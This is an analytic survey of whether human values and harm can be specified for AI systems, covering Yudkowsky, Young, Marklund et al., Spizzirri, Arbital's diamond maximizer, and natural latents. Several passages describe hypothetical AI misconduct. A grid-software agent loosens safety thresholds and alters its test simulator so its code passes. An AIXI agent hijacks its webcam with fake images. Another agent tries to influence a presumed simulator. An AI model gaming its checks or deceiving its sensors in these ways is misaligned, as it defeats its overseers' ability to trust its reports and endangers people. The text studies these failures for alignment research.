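Dai does not measure how much people's conclusions vary, so the objection establishes only a possibility. Yudkowsky still has to exclude that possibility if he wants to speak of *the* function behind a person's moral judgments. His 2008 essay makes some allowance for it by referring to the ideal morality a person would reach "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent".

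### Three theses and an effective description

In the exchange below Dai's post, a reader posting as RobbBB divided Yudkowsky's view into three claims:

- *A semantic thesis.* More precise versions of "fair", "harm" and "obligation" are reasonable candidates for what these words mean, just as a definition based on genes would be a reasonable improvement on the everyday idea of a dog.
- *A metaphysical thesis.* These precise versions commit us only to the ordinary objects of physics, logic and mathematics, and not to divine commands or an irreducible "oughtness".
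- *A normative thesis.* It is useful to go on using moral language, as long as we give it such precise meanings.

Dai disputed the semantic thesis but saw no obvious objection to the other two if it were granted. Another reader observed that many reductionist theories of morality, such as Jackson's, include all three. The three theses are therefore not enough to distinguish Yudkowsky's position.

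The semantic thesis matters because long arguments that use vague words can go wrong. One reader gave the joke proof that all natural numbers are interesting. If some were not, there would be a smallest uninteresting number, and being the smallest would make it interesting. The proof fails if we define an interesting number as one that has a theorem named after it, because being the smallest number without such a theorem doesn't give it one. But some people will say this definition isn't what they meant by "interesting".

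Yudkowsky liked the division into three theses but wanted to make the slightly stronger claim that logical talk uses axioms to narrow down a range of possible models. He also introduced the term *effective* description, meaning one that people can write down and apply without consulting their own reactions. He said he had not given morality an effective description. His moral arguments appeal to reasons he hopes others share, and he does not derive them from axioms. But he claims that those reasons have an effective description, and that any idealised version of them would have one too.

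Dai asked whether calling fairness and rightness logical functions meant only that an algorithm can describe how people think about morality, or that people's reasons are unknown axioms of a consistent system. The first claim is too weak, because it is equally true of literary criticism, and the second seems too strong for anyone to assert at present.

The dilemma is a reasonable objection. A function can describe even a person whose verdicts depend on their mood and the order of the arguments, if it takes both as inputs along with the case. But a specification of fairness needs a function of the case alone. For one person to have such a function, their reflection would have to reach the same verdict on a case whichever route it took. For careful people to share one, they would all have to reach the same verdict, and the function might still be too long for anyone to write down. The pie and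 stone tablet examples give little support to any of these further claims.

A writer could keep only the verdicts that come out the same in every order and for every careful person. These would probably include an equal three-way split of the found pie and a ban on torture for fun. But the function would then give no answer in many of the cases people argue about.

Another reader defended Yudkowsky by imagining a note with a number on it, sealed in a box. We can know that the box contains a number even if we can never find out which one, and likewise we might know what kind of thing morality is without knowing its content. But the analogy assumes that morality has content, as the box has a note in it. Dai had suggested in 2011, in comments on *A Defense of Naive Metaethics*, that some uses of "I ought to do this" may not mean anything, although "if you want this, you ought to do that" clearly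 does.

### Searching for a simple or a complex answer

One of Yudkowsky's defenders compared present-day moral thinkers with the Pythagoreans, the ancient Greek school that studied numbers. The Pythagoreans had no rigorous definition of number and split into rival camps over whether irrational numbers exist. Their confusion did not make arithmetic impossible, and later mathematicians made their concepts precise. Moral thinkers may be in the same position.

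The comparison shows that confusion and quarrels don't prove that a subject has no precise form, but it uses a subject that turned out to have one. Dai replied that the claim was never that careful moral reasoning is impossible, only that nobody knows how to do it yet and that it may be impossible. When asked for another subject like morality, Dai suggested the question of which sets really exist.

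Dai also explained why it matters whether the answer is simple. Decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, has no agreed definition of a correct choice either. But researchers can reasonably expect that definition to be fairly simple, and this guides their search even though they can't yet reason carefully about it. They lack this guidance with morality, because human values may well be complex.

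All three functions in the table fit the found pie. Someone who expects fairness to be simple has a reason to try equal shares first and keep it until a case contradicts it. If fairness is complex, the simplest function that fits the known cases is probably wrong somewhere. Testing equal shares on a hundred found pies would not show whether it is fair for the pie that Yancy helped to bake. Yudkowsky thinks that human values are complex, so on his view simplicity cannot guide the search.

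## Arguments that values cannot be fully specified for a machine

A machine that acts on people's behalf needs some statement of what to bring about and what to avoid, so builders of AI systems have a practical interest in whether anyone could write out the function behind "right" or "harm". Several writers argue that no such statement could be complete. It matters whether they show that the task is impossible, like writing first-order axioms that only the natural numbers satisfy, or only that it is hard, like copying out a telephone directory by hand.

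### From numbers to morality

A commenter on *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* guessed that Yudkowsky was building up to a warning that morality should be even harder to specify than numbers. Numbers seem simple, but specifying them uniquely depends on a subtle difference between two logics, and morality seems much less simple.

This inference wrongly assumes that simple things are easier to fix by axioms than complicated ones. A set of 100 dots with arrows drawn between them at random is much messier than the number series, but it is finite, so a single first-order sentence can fix it.

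Many practical choices are finite too. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a patient is awake, describe every situation in which a hospital robot has to decide whether to act. The facts have 1,048,576 possible combinations, and a table with a verdict for each one settles every case, as long as the 20 facts keep their meanings. With 100 facts, the table would need about 1.3 × 10³⁰ rows. Nobody could fill it in, but only because it is too long, and a finished table would still rule out every unintended model.

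Nonstandard numbers also seldom affect a decision. A shopkeeper whose axioms allow them still gives the right change. They can matter when a goal has no time limit, but adding a deadline removes the difficulty. Unintended readings of moral words, however, affect ordinary cases. In the village with three acts, dropping one platitude left it open whether Ann was right to return a purse. This effect on ordinary cases, rather than anything like nonstandard numbers, may well make values harder to specify than numbers.

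The history of the number axioms does support a more modest conclusion, that feeling sure a concept is clear is poor evidence that one's axioms fix it. Keferstein knew what numbers were, but Dedekind showed that the facts Keferstein thought captured them also held of systems with extra elements that are not numbers. Someone who feels sure what fairness is may have made the same mistake in defining it. That mistake may be harder to discover, because people often disagree about whether a proposed counterexample to a definition of fairness is unfair, whereas everyone agrees that Dedekind's extra elements are not numbers.

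### Complexity and fragility

Yudkowsky expects human values to be hard to specify because, as he claims in *Complexity of value*, they have no short description. This argument does not depend on infinity. He is referring to *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces something. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses will almost certainly have to contain the whole list, or something nearly as long. Yudkowsky thinks that if an AI had to do the right thing without ever consulting people again, its goal would have to contain a large amount of information.

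He starts from a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that many people value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. He argues that freedom cannot be removed from the list by treating it as a means to happiness. A machine with little power that cared only about happiness might give people slightly more freedom to make them slightly happier. But a very powerful one could produce more happiness by creating a huge number of brains set to maximum happiness, with no freedom at all.

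Yudkowsky also imagines someone explaining "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person living in a simulation. Each time, the explainer has to add a requirement that did not follow from the earlier ones, such as that friends should be real. The conversation is like the one with the newly created logician in *Logical Pinpointing*, except that nobody knows how many more rules are needed.

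Yudkowsky argues that no clever principle will shorten the description of human values, pointing out that most strings of 1,000 bytes cannot be compressed. There are 256¹⁰⁰⁰ such strings but only about 256⁹⁹⁰ descriptions of 990 bytes or fewer, so fewer than one string in 10²⁴ can be shortened by ten bytes or more. (Yudkowsky gives the more cautious figure of one in 1,024.) But this applies to strings chosen at random, and human values did not arise that way. Even data that looks random can have a short description, as the first million digits of π do, because a short program can print them.

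Yudkowsky allows that a fairly small program might pick out human values by re-running evolution until it produced a species like ours. He sets this aside because the program would need unrealistic computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species along the way. He therefore claims that no short description is both knowable and usable in practice. This makes the task hard but not impossible, since something with no short description, such as a telephone directory, can still be written out in full.

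Yudkowsky claims that small omissions from a specification of value can be disastrous, which he calls the *fragility* of value. This makes a long specification much more dangerous to write. An AI with 950 of the 1,000 bytes that describe worthwhile happiness might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it, if the missing bytes required a conscious being to experience the happiness. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* compares this to dialling nine of the ten digits of a telephone number correctly, which does not connect you to somebody 90% similar to your friend.

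Grace (2019) sets out this argument in *But exactly how complex and fragile* and admits to being confused about it. How fragile values are depends partly on how they combine. Suppose ten things matter, each scored from 0 to 1, and a machine raises nine of the scores to 1 and leaves the tenth at 0. The outcome is worth 0.9 if its value is the average of the scores, but 0 if it is their product. Consciousness seems to be like a factor in a product, since little else on Frankena's list is worth having without it. Adventure seems more like one score in an average, so a world without it might still be a decent place to live. Yudkowsky's argument requires only that some omissions be fatal, but someone writing a specification who knew which ones they were could check for those first.

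Comments on Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* raise further objections. One reader thinks the essay's claim that value is fragile has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the range of possible goals and how to sample from it. Another compares human values to the 8,000-part function that the chess computer Deep Blue used to evaluate positions, and argues that if its programmers had lost every part, they could have built something just as good from the aim of winning at chess. Somebody answers that people care about the parts themselves, and that if Deep Blue had found joy in its parts, keeping only the aim of winning would have been a disaster for it. This answer is convincing for friendship and music, but less so for hatred of outsiders, which another reader would happily see people lose.

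One commenter agrees that relentless pursuit of an imprecise goal would probably produce a dull universe, but only if a single system gained an overwhelming advantage over everything else. On this view, the claim that value is fragile depends partly on how much power one machine will have.

More recently, critics have pointed to language models. They say that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could judge everyday moral cases about as well as a fairly thoughtful person, so the numbers that determine its responses must contain some description of human values. If they are right, such a description is possible, but it is extremely long, nobody wrote it by hand, and its information came from text that people had written. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that values are complex.

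### Young's impossibility theorem

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, makes the stronger claim that harm cannot be completely specified for any system if something outside the system determines what harm is. The argument uses information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another.

Let O be the true classification, which marks every possible state of the world as harmful or not harmful. The *entropy* H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain we are whether a randomly chosen state is harmful before we consult anything. If half of all states are harmful, the entropy is 1 bit. If a tenth are harmful, it is about 0.47 bits, because guessing "not harmful" is usually correct.

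Let I be the information in the specification. The *conditional entropy* H(O|I) is the uncertainty that remains after we consult it. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains conditional entropy as the average number of bits it takes to communicate one fact to somebody who already knows the other. The *mutual information* I(O;I) is the amount of uncertainty that the specification removes:

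- I(O;I) = H(O) − H(O|I)

Mutual information can never be greater than entropy, a standard result that *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) also states. Young's theorem is that when O is external to the specification, mutual information is always strictly less:

- I(O;I) < H(O)

The proof has two steps:

1. O is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks.
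2. A complete specification would make I(O;I) equal to H(O), so that I fully determined O. This contradicts step 1.

The whole proof depends on step 1, which says that O contains information that is not in I. This means that H(O|I) is greater than 0, which restates the theorem, by the equation for mutual information. Young supports the step by comparing a specification to a map, which cannot contain everything about the territory. But a specification of harm only has to classify states correctly, and it can do that without containing everything about the world.

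Suppose a pharmacist works out that four of 16 medicines would harm a patient with an allergy, and enters their names into a dispensing machine. The patient's body determines which medicines are harmful, so the true classification is external to the machine in the ordinary sense. Yet for a medicine chosen at random, the uncertainty about whether it is harmful, H(O), is about 0.81 bits, and the list removes all of it.

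The theorem is therefore false if "external" means only that something else determines what counts as harm, and if it means that the specification leaves out part of the truth, the theorem is true but assumes what Young set out to prove.

Young also argues from the ambiguity of words like "harm", defining the *semantic entropy* of a word as the entropy of its possible meanings. If "harm" meant physical injury with probability ½, and emotional distress and economic damage with probability ¼ each, its semantic entropy would be 1.5 bits. Young conjectures that no formal system can guarantee alignment when semantic entropy is above 0. The argument is that ambiguity makes H(O) positive, and that mutual information must therefore be less than H(O). This does not follow, because mutual information can equal a positive entropy. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an accurate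 record of the result has 1 bit of mutual information with it.

Ambiguity causes a different problem. In Young's example, a hospital system instructed to minimise harm has to choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and treating one with severe injuries. If "harm" has no settled meaning in such cases, there is no correct classification that the specification could fail to capture. The hospital has to decide which meaning it wants, and can then write that into the specification.

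Even a correct proof of the inequality would not support Young's conclusion that near-complete specifications are impossible too, because the inequality is compatible with a specification that captures 99.9999% of the information. Young proposes measuring the share a specification captures as I(O;I)/H(O), and estimating H(O) from how much people disagree about harm. But disagreement is different from entropy. If everybody agreed on which 500 of 1,000 cases were harmful, the entropy of the labels would still be 1 bit per case.

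Young expects some readers to say they already knew harm was hard to specify, and replies that the contribution is to prove the difficulty unavoidable. But the pharmacist avoids the difficulty in a narrow task. If a machine acts in every area of life, anyone writing its specification would very plausibly miss something, but the evidence for this comes from people's experience of writing rules, and information theory adds nothing to it.

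### How many bits a safe goal needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a less absolute but more informative theorem, which gives a minimum number of bits that a safe goal must contain. The theorem covers goals that score only outcomes, not the actions that produce them. In their model, a designer gives a machine a fixed approximation of their real preferences. The machine then learns how the world works and does whatever scores best on the approximation.

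In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It also modifies the simulator so that the code keeps passing. The score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The designer can correct the goal once somebody notices this failure, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

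A simplified version of their model shows where the number comes from. Imagine that all possible outcomes fall at random into n groups, and that the machine will be able to achieve only the outcomes in one group. The designer has to fix the goal without knowing which group it will be. Since the machine will choose the highest-scoring outcome in that group, the goal has to put a safe outcome at the top of nearly every group. If a share s of all outcomes are safe, and the designer wants a safe result with probability v, the goal must contain at least this many bits of information about the designer's preferences:

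- n × [v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))]

With a million groups, 1% of outcomes safe and a 90% chance of a safe result, the minimum is about 5.5 bits per group, or 5.5 million bits in all. That is roughly 0.7 megabytes, smaller than many photo files.

Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be prohibitively large. They suggest that specifying a single outcome of the coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that the goal would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula measures only the bits needed to find *some* safe outcome, which is about 20 if one outcome in a million is safe. It reaches terabytes per group only if safe outcomes are vastly rarer than that.

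They may be that rare, since most conceivable arrangements of matter are useless to people. But the theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that flooding one town is bad reveals nothing about flooding the next. Human values have obvious patterns, and one general statement can classify a vast number of outcomes. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of similar outcomes that share a value, but they still assume that the groups are independent. They leave other kinds of generalisation to future work.

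The theorem therefore describes how much information a safe goal needs, but the amount depends on untested assumptions. It also applies only when the goal is fixed in advance and a highly capable machine pursues it. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, a machine with sufficiently limited capabilities can be more useful than one acting blindly, even if its goal contains very little information. They also suggest letting the machine update its goal as it interacts with its designer.

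### The specification trap

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri 2026), which first appeared in December 2025, centers on the difference between a fixed goal and one that people keep revising. An earlier version called the failures of value specification structural impossibilities. The April 2026 version disclaims any objection to specification as such and argues only that a *closed* specification, one that no longer changes in response to the activity it governs, is not enough to keep a machine's values reliable as the machine becomes more capable and meets new situations. The argument combines three philosophical problems, some of which support this conclusion better than others.

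In the 18th century, David Hume observed that purely factual statements never imply what ought to be done. Records of human behaviour are factual, and a record of somebody preferring one answer to another looks the same whether the preference reflects a deep conviction, a passing whim or a misunderstanding of the options. This is a good reason to doubt that data alone can produce a specification of values. But people can still write down a norm directly, such as "do not lie to patients", just as they can use Peano's axioms without first deriving them from physics.

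Spizzirri replies that assuming a norm only relocates the gap between facts and norms. That is true, but every specification starts from an assumption. Revising the specification daily would not close the gap either, because the feedback behind the revisions is also a record of what people say and do. Hume's point is therefore no reason to prefer a changing specification to a fixed one.

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. If Berlin is right, no utility function can represent human values completely, but other specifications might. Suppose policy A does well on liberty and badly on equality, policy B does the reverse, and policy C does worse than either on both counts. Axioms can state that A and B are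 both better than C, that neither A nor B is better than the other, and that they are not equally good.

Spizzirri objects that a machine still has to choose between policies A and B, which means using a hidden weighting, choosing arbitrarily or asking somebody. But if there is no fact about which policy is better, an arbitrary choice does not go against anyone's values. People face such choices too, and Spizzirri accepts that a changing specification does not remove them.

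The remaining problem does count against fixed specifications in particular. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the *frame problem* of how a reasoning system can determine what changes and what stays the same when it acts. Spizzirri extends it to values, arguing that a machine's own work creates circumstances its builders did not foresee, where it is no longer clear how the old value words apply. Suppose the builders require "transparency", by which they mean clear explanations of the machine's reasoning. Later the machine becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answers. "Transparency" could now mean clear explanation or faithful explanation. Both readings fit every case the builders had considered, so those cases never fixed the word's meaning, a failure similar to those that Padoa's test detects.

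This makes it likely that some fixed rules will fail, but not that all will. A rule against poisoning a city's water still works after many inventions. A fixed rule can also refer to something that changes, as in "follow the hospital's current consent policy", and a constitution can include a procedure for amending it. Spizzirri calls a system closed when both its objective and the concepts through which it interprets values are fixed. So a rule that refers to current policy might avoid the trap even if its wording never changes.

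Spizzirri mainly argues that attempts to solve one of these problems run into another. More behavioural data helps little if the people who supply it have conflicting values, and keeping several objectives instead of one helps little if their meaning changes. This is a reasonable criticism of current methods, though Spizzirri concedes that it does not prove that no fixed specification could solve all three problems. Spizzirri also cites experiments by Lynch and colleagues in 2025, in which language models with access to tools behaved worse than ordinary tests had suggested. These experiments show that good behaviour in tests does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, but they do not show that a fixed goal caused the bad behaviour.

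Other recent arguments rely on the limits of computation. As Spizzirri reports, Szasz argued in 2026 that no program can always determine whether behaviour fulfils the intention behind an open-ended task, and Yao argued in 2025 that checking whether a machine's behaviour is safe is computationally intractable. These are limits on checking, and people can specify things they cannot check. For example, no program can determine, for every program, whether it halts, but the phrase "programs that halt after finitely many steps" specifies exactly which programs are meant. Szasz also claims that no finite description of prohibited behaviour can match the intention behind certain tasks. This claim concerns specification, but in Spizzirri's account it covers only tasks that already cannot be finitely described.

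Spizzirri recommends an *open* specification, which changes continuously as the machine interacts with people and experiences the consequences of its actions. Spizzirri acknowledges the objection that this may be only a placeholder for a solution. An open specification also requires a way to tell good changes from bad ones. If a machine comes to interpret "consent" differently after a year of conversations, its builders need to know whether it has learned something or its users have manipulated it. Yudkowsky faced a similar difficulty in distinguishing a change of mind after hearing a good argument from one after taking a pill.

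Spizzirri worries that the rules for monitoring an open system could themselves become closed, but perhaps some of them should. A standard for detecting manipulation is itself a specification, and it offers no protection if the people it guards against can persuade the machine to revise it. An open specification would therefore probably need a part that stays fixed, and somebody would have to write that part correctly in advance.

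## Writing a goal in terms of the physical world: the diamond example

Harm and consent are hard to define, so perhaps the builders of an AI system should practise on something simpler. Yudkowsky suggested diamond in 2015 on Arbital, a website he had co-founded to explain mathematics and the problems of AI. *Diamond maximizer* asks for a program that would make as much diamond as is physically possible, running on an unimaginably large computer. Nobody has to define happiness and computing power is plentiful, so the complexity of human values and the slowness of machines can't explain any difficulty that remains.

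The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms that share electrons with exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has. The goal adds up the time that each atom spends bonded in this way, so a diamond that lasts two years counts twice as much as one that lasts one year.

Strictly, this definition also covers some carbon atoms that are not in diamond. In neopentane, a gas with five carbon atoms in each molecule, the central atom is bonded to the other four. In lonsdaleite, a rare mineral found in meteorites, every atom inside the crystal has four carbon neighbours, but the layers stack differently than in diamond. Neopentane is harmless here, because a machine would score nearly five times as much by making diamond from the same carbon. Lonsdaleite would score as well as diamond. Arbital accepts any exact definition whose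 maximum is something people would call diamond, and a builder who cared about the stacking could add a clause about it.

### Two gaps between the definition and the machine

A system's *ontology* is the basic kinds of thing its model of the world is built from. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes two gaps that a definition of diamond has to bridge.

- *Unknown substrate.* The builders may not know what the world is ultimately made of. The definition mentions protons, protons consist of quarks, and quarks may consist of something that nobody has discovered.
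- *Unknown representation.* Even builders who knew all of physics might not know how the system represents diamond in its model of the world.

Lewis's detective could introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" because the listeners already understood the rest of the sentence. In a new machine, none of the words in the definition of diamond have a meaning yet, so somebody has to connect "carbon" and "bonded" to whatever representations the machine has.

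The second gap is widest for AIXI, a theoretical agent described by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that might be generating its sensory input and gives more weight to those that have predicted the input well. If the input comes from a webcam, the builders know what each program's output means, because it has to match the webcam's data, but they don't know what anything else in the program means. One program may contain a model of every atom in the room, but no general rule would find that model or count the diamonds in it.

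The builders can therefore only give AIXI goals about webcam images. If they ask for pictures of diamonds, its best plan is to take control of the webcam and show it photographs, which can produce the same bits as real diamonds. A stricter test on the images would not help, because two worlds can produce identical webcam images even if only one contains diamonds, and a goal that depends only on images must score both the same. This is Padoa's test again, with images as the old vocabulary and diamond as the new term. Extra cameras make the deception harder, but a sufficiently capable machine could feed false images to those too.

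### An agent that can only imagine atoms

The builders could instead fix the representation in advance. Arbital gives the example of builders who know the chemistry of 1900 but no nuclear physics. Every hypothesis their agent considers is a simulated universe of classical, indivisible atoms. Each simulated atom has a type, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The goal is to maximise the number of type-6 atoms whose list contains exactly four other type-6 atoms. A fixed rule converts each simulated universe into the webcam images it would produce, so the agent can test its hypotheses against what it sees.

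The agent can now count diamond in every universe it can imagine, which seems to close both gaps. But the real world is not made of classical atoms, and the agent will eventually see the results of experiments on nuclei. A person would conclude that carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would go on valuing diamonds. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding* and says that nobody has proposed a formula for it. The agent can't take the step because none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus.

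The table uses invented numbers to show what happens instead. Following the standard rule for updating probabilities, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's probability before the experiments by the probability of the results under that hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Before the experiments | Probability it gave to the results | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical atoms and nothing unusual | Almost 1 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 10⁻⁶⁰ |
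| Classical atoms that form a giant computer, which simulates nuclear physics and controls the webcam | 10⁻²⁰ | Almost 1 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Nuclei and quantum fields | 0 | Almost 1 | 0 |

Though absurd, the giant computer hypothesis ends up 10⁴⁰ times as probable as the hypothesis of ordinary classical atoms. The true hypothesis started at probability zero, so no evidence can raise its probability.

The agent now believes that every diamond on Earth is a pattern in the giant computer's memory and contains no carbon atoms. Its goal counts only diamond in the imagined outer universe that contains the computer, so it chooses its actions for their effects there. Arbital says it is not obvious what the agent would do. It might, for example, try to influence whoever it thinks is running the simulation.

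An agent that gives nuclear universes zero probability makes the same choices as one that gives them a positive probability but the same score whatever happens in them. An agent chooses between actions by comparing their average scores, weighted by probability. A hypothesis with zero probability adds nothing to any action's average, and one with a constant score adds the same amount to every action's, so neither affects the choice. This is why Arbital describes the agent as caring only about diamonds made of *fundamental* carbon.

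The definition picks out the right atoms in every universe the agent considers. The failure comes from the list of universes, so no further axiom about carbon would prevent it.

Builders today know about nuclei and would not make this exact mistake. But physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and there may be something more fundamental. A realistic system would also change its level of description to suit the task, thinking about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. Arbital predicts that such a system would find a more efficient way of representing diamond long before it discovered any new physics, and the goal could stop referring to diamond at that point.

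A commenter on the page thinks the problem comes from the choice of example. In their view, diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write it directly into a hand-made model of the world, which everybody agrees would be hopeless for anything people really value. A system that had learned from experience what "programmer" means could use the same method to work out what programmers were under a new physics. This seems right about hand-made models, but it moves the problem to what the system learns. The commenter also grants that getting a machine to care about things in the world at all is a real problem.

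### Carbon-14 and the chimpanzee

Rebinding can also raise questions that have no answer in physics. A chemist in 1900 could have defined carbon by its atomic weight, as the element whose atoms weigh about twelve times as much as hydrogen atoms, or by the bonds it forms. Both definitions fitted every sample anyone knew of. Then physicists discovered carbon-14, which has eight neutrons instead of the usual six. It forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier, so it counts as carbon only under the definition based on bonds. A machine couldn't work out whether its builders wanted diamonds made of carbon-14 even from a complete knowledge of the isotope.

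Arbital's own pages show how easily this question can be answered by accident. The definition in *Diamond maximizer* allows any number of neutrons, so carbon-14 counts. *Ontology identification problem* suggests searching a machine's model of the world for things made of six parts of one kind, six of another and six of a third, that share parts of the first kind with four similar things. This describes the electrons, protons and neutrons of ordinary carbon without naming them, much as a Ramsey sentence would. But it excludes carbon-14, as well as carbon-13, which makes up about 1% of natural carbon. An atom counts only if it and its four neighbours all fit the description, so about 5% of the atoms inside an ordinary diamond would not count.

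For diamonds, the builders can settle the matter by decree, because hardly anyone cares about the answer. Arbital contrasts this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of someone we should care about greatly. People formed the concept of a person by dealing with whole human minds. They later learned that minds have parts, and that some animals have some of these parts, such as planning and empathy, but not others, such as complex grammar. Two biologists could agree about every region of a chimpanzee's brain and still disagree about how much its suffering matters. A rule that redefined "person" in terms of brain regions would settle this moral question, even if its author had never thought about chimpanzees.

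Not every translation is a moral decision, however. Any sensible rule would count ordinary carbon as carbon. Arbital suggests using a formal rule for the clear cases and having the system recognise the doubtful ones and ask its programmers about them. The system would then also have to keep track of who its programmers were. If its goal described them as made of carbon atoms, a change in its model of physics could make them as hard to identify as the diamonds.

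### A rule for translating goals

De Blanc (2011) made the first attempt at a general rule in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers the corridor has five places.

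De Blanc looks for a pair of translations, one from the new model to the old and one from the old to the new. With a good pair, the agent can predict what will happen in either model by translating its situation into the other, predicting there, and translating back. A computer adjusts the translations step by step to minimize the prediction errors. In the best of ten runs, each end of the new corridor corresponded to the same end of the old one. The second place corresponded to the old second place, the fourth to the old third, and the middle place was split almost equally between the old second and third. The goal therefore carries over as most people would expect, and the agent goes to the right end.

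The example is favourable because the agent can see when it has reached the right end. Suppose its goal had been to stand in the third of the four places. The same translation gives the fourth place in the new corridor a value of 1 and the middle place about 0.5, so the agent goes to the fourth. That is correct if the builders meant "one step from the right end" but wrong if they meant "third from the left". These were the same place in the old corridor, and neither model contains information about which description the builders cared about.

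De Blanc also requires the translation to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the labels of their states. If the models have three states with the symmetry of rock, paper and scissors, the translation could therefore attach a goal about one state to any of the three.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, says that it works only for models with finitely many states, and adds that the computation is impractical for large ones. He also suggests that programmers could translate a goal into a family of possible ontologies before switching the machine on. This would have helped the classical-atom agent only if the family had included nuclear physics.

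### Pointers to things nobody observes

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment theory, thinks that human values raise the same problem even if nobody tries to write them down. In *The Pointers Problem*, he points out that people care about things they can't see. You may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, and not merely want to believe it. Your friend's happiness is a *latent variable* in your model of the world, meaning that it helps explain what you observe but you don't observe it directly. Trees, cars and atoms are latent variables too, since the eye receives only light.

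Some latent variables correspond to nothing in the world. A person might want ghosts to be happy, and it is unclear what a machine should do if there are no ghosts. If the machine adopts the person's model of the world, it will make that model's mistakes. If it uses a better model, the things the person values may not appear in it. The *pointers problem* is to work out which things in the world, if any, a person's latent variables correspond to. Wentworth considers this the main conceptual obstacle to alignment and thinks the difficult part is the correspondence, not the values.

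Wentworth hopes that useful concepts are often not arbitrary. Examining one tree reveals a lot about other trees, so even an alien with a very different model of the world would have a reason to notice the pattern. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that many kinds of learner, human and artificial, will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts because those concepts are useful in the world they share. It resembles Lewis's idea that some properties are more eligible than others to be meanings, but it replaces his ranking of properties with a testable claim about learning.

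Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when one learner's concept must be available to another. Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world. They call Alice's concept a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation.* Once you know the value of the concept, learning about one part tells you nothing more about the other.
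- *Redundancy.* You can work out the value of the concept from either part alone.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container approximately meets both conditions. You can work out the temperature from any fair-sized portion of the gas, and once you know it, the motions of the molecules in one portion are almost no help in predicting the motions in a distant one. Diamond may also qualify, because you can work out the crystal structure from a chip taken from either end of a stone.

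The theorem requires only that Bob's concept satisfy mediation, and concludes that the value of Bob's concept determines the value of Alice's. The exact version has a short proof. Once the value of Bob's concept is fixed, the two parts of the world are independent, so Alice's concept as worked out from the first part is independent of Alice's concept as worked out from the second. But by redundancy the two results are always equal. Two independent quantities that are always equal cannot vary, so Alice's concept has a single value for each value of Bob's.

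No weaker condition would give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use a complete description of the first part as his concept, because that trivially satisfies mediation. For the guarantee to hold in that case, Alice's concept must be recoverable from the first part alone. By the same argument, it must also be recoverable from the second part alone.

The result also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then 1,000 more. The second batch nearly always shows which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side that was.

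This result is a good answer to the fear that an AI system's concepts might be entirely alien, but its conditions are hard to meet. Alice and Bob have to agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts, and for many parts of the world no natural latent exists. Nobody has shown that fairness or harm is a natural latent. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists, not that anyone can find it. If Bob's concept is a complete description of half the gas, it determines the temperature, but someone still has to know how to calculate the temperature from it.

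### Whether different models form matching concepts

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that as AI models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality. A representation is the list of numbers that a model computes from an input. Researchers measure this convergence by giving two models the same inputs and checking whether inputs with similar representations in one model also have similar representations in the other.

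Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual measures exaggerate the agreement. Models with longer lists of numbers look more alike by chance, and so do models with more layers, because researchers report the best match among all pairs of layers. To correct for this, Gröger, Wen and Brbić measured how much similarity remained after they shuffled the inputs so that the items no longer corresponded. They applied the correction to 204 pairs of one vision model and one language model, using 1,024 images with matching texts.

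*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs. Before the correction, CKA scores rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, which is still not negligible. Another measure is the percentage of each item's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both models, which would be about 1% by chance. Its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are becoming more alike in which things they represent as close together, but not in how close those things are.

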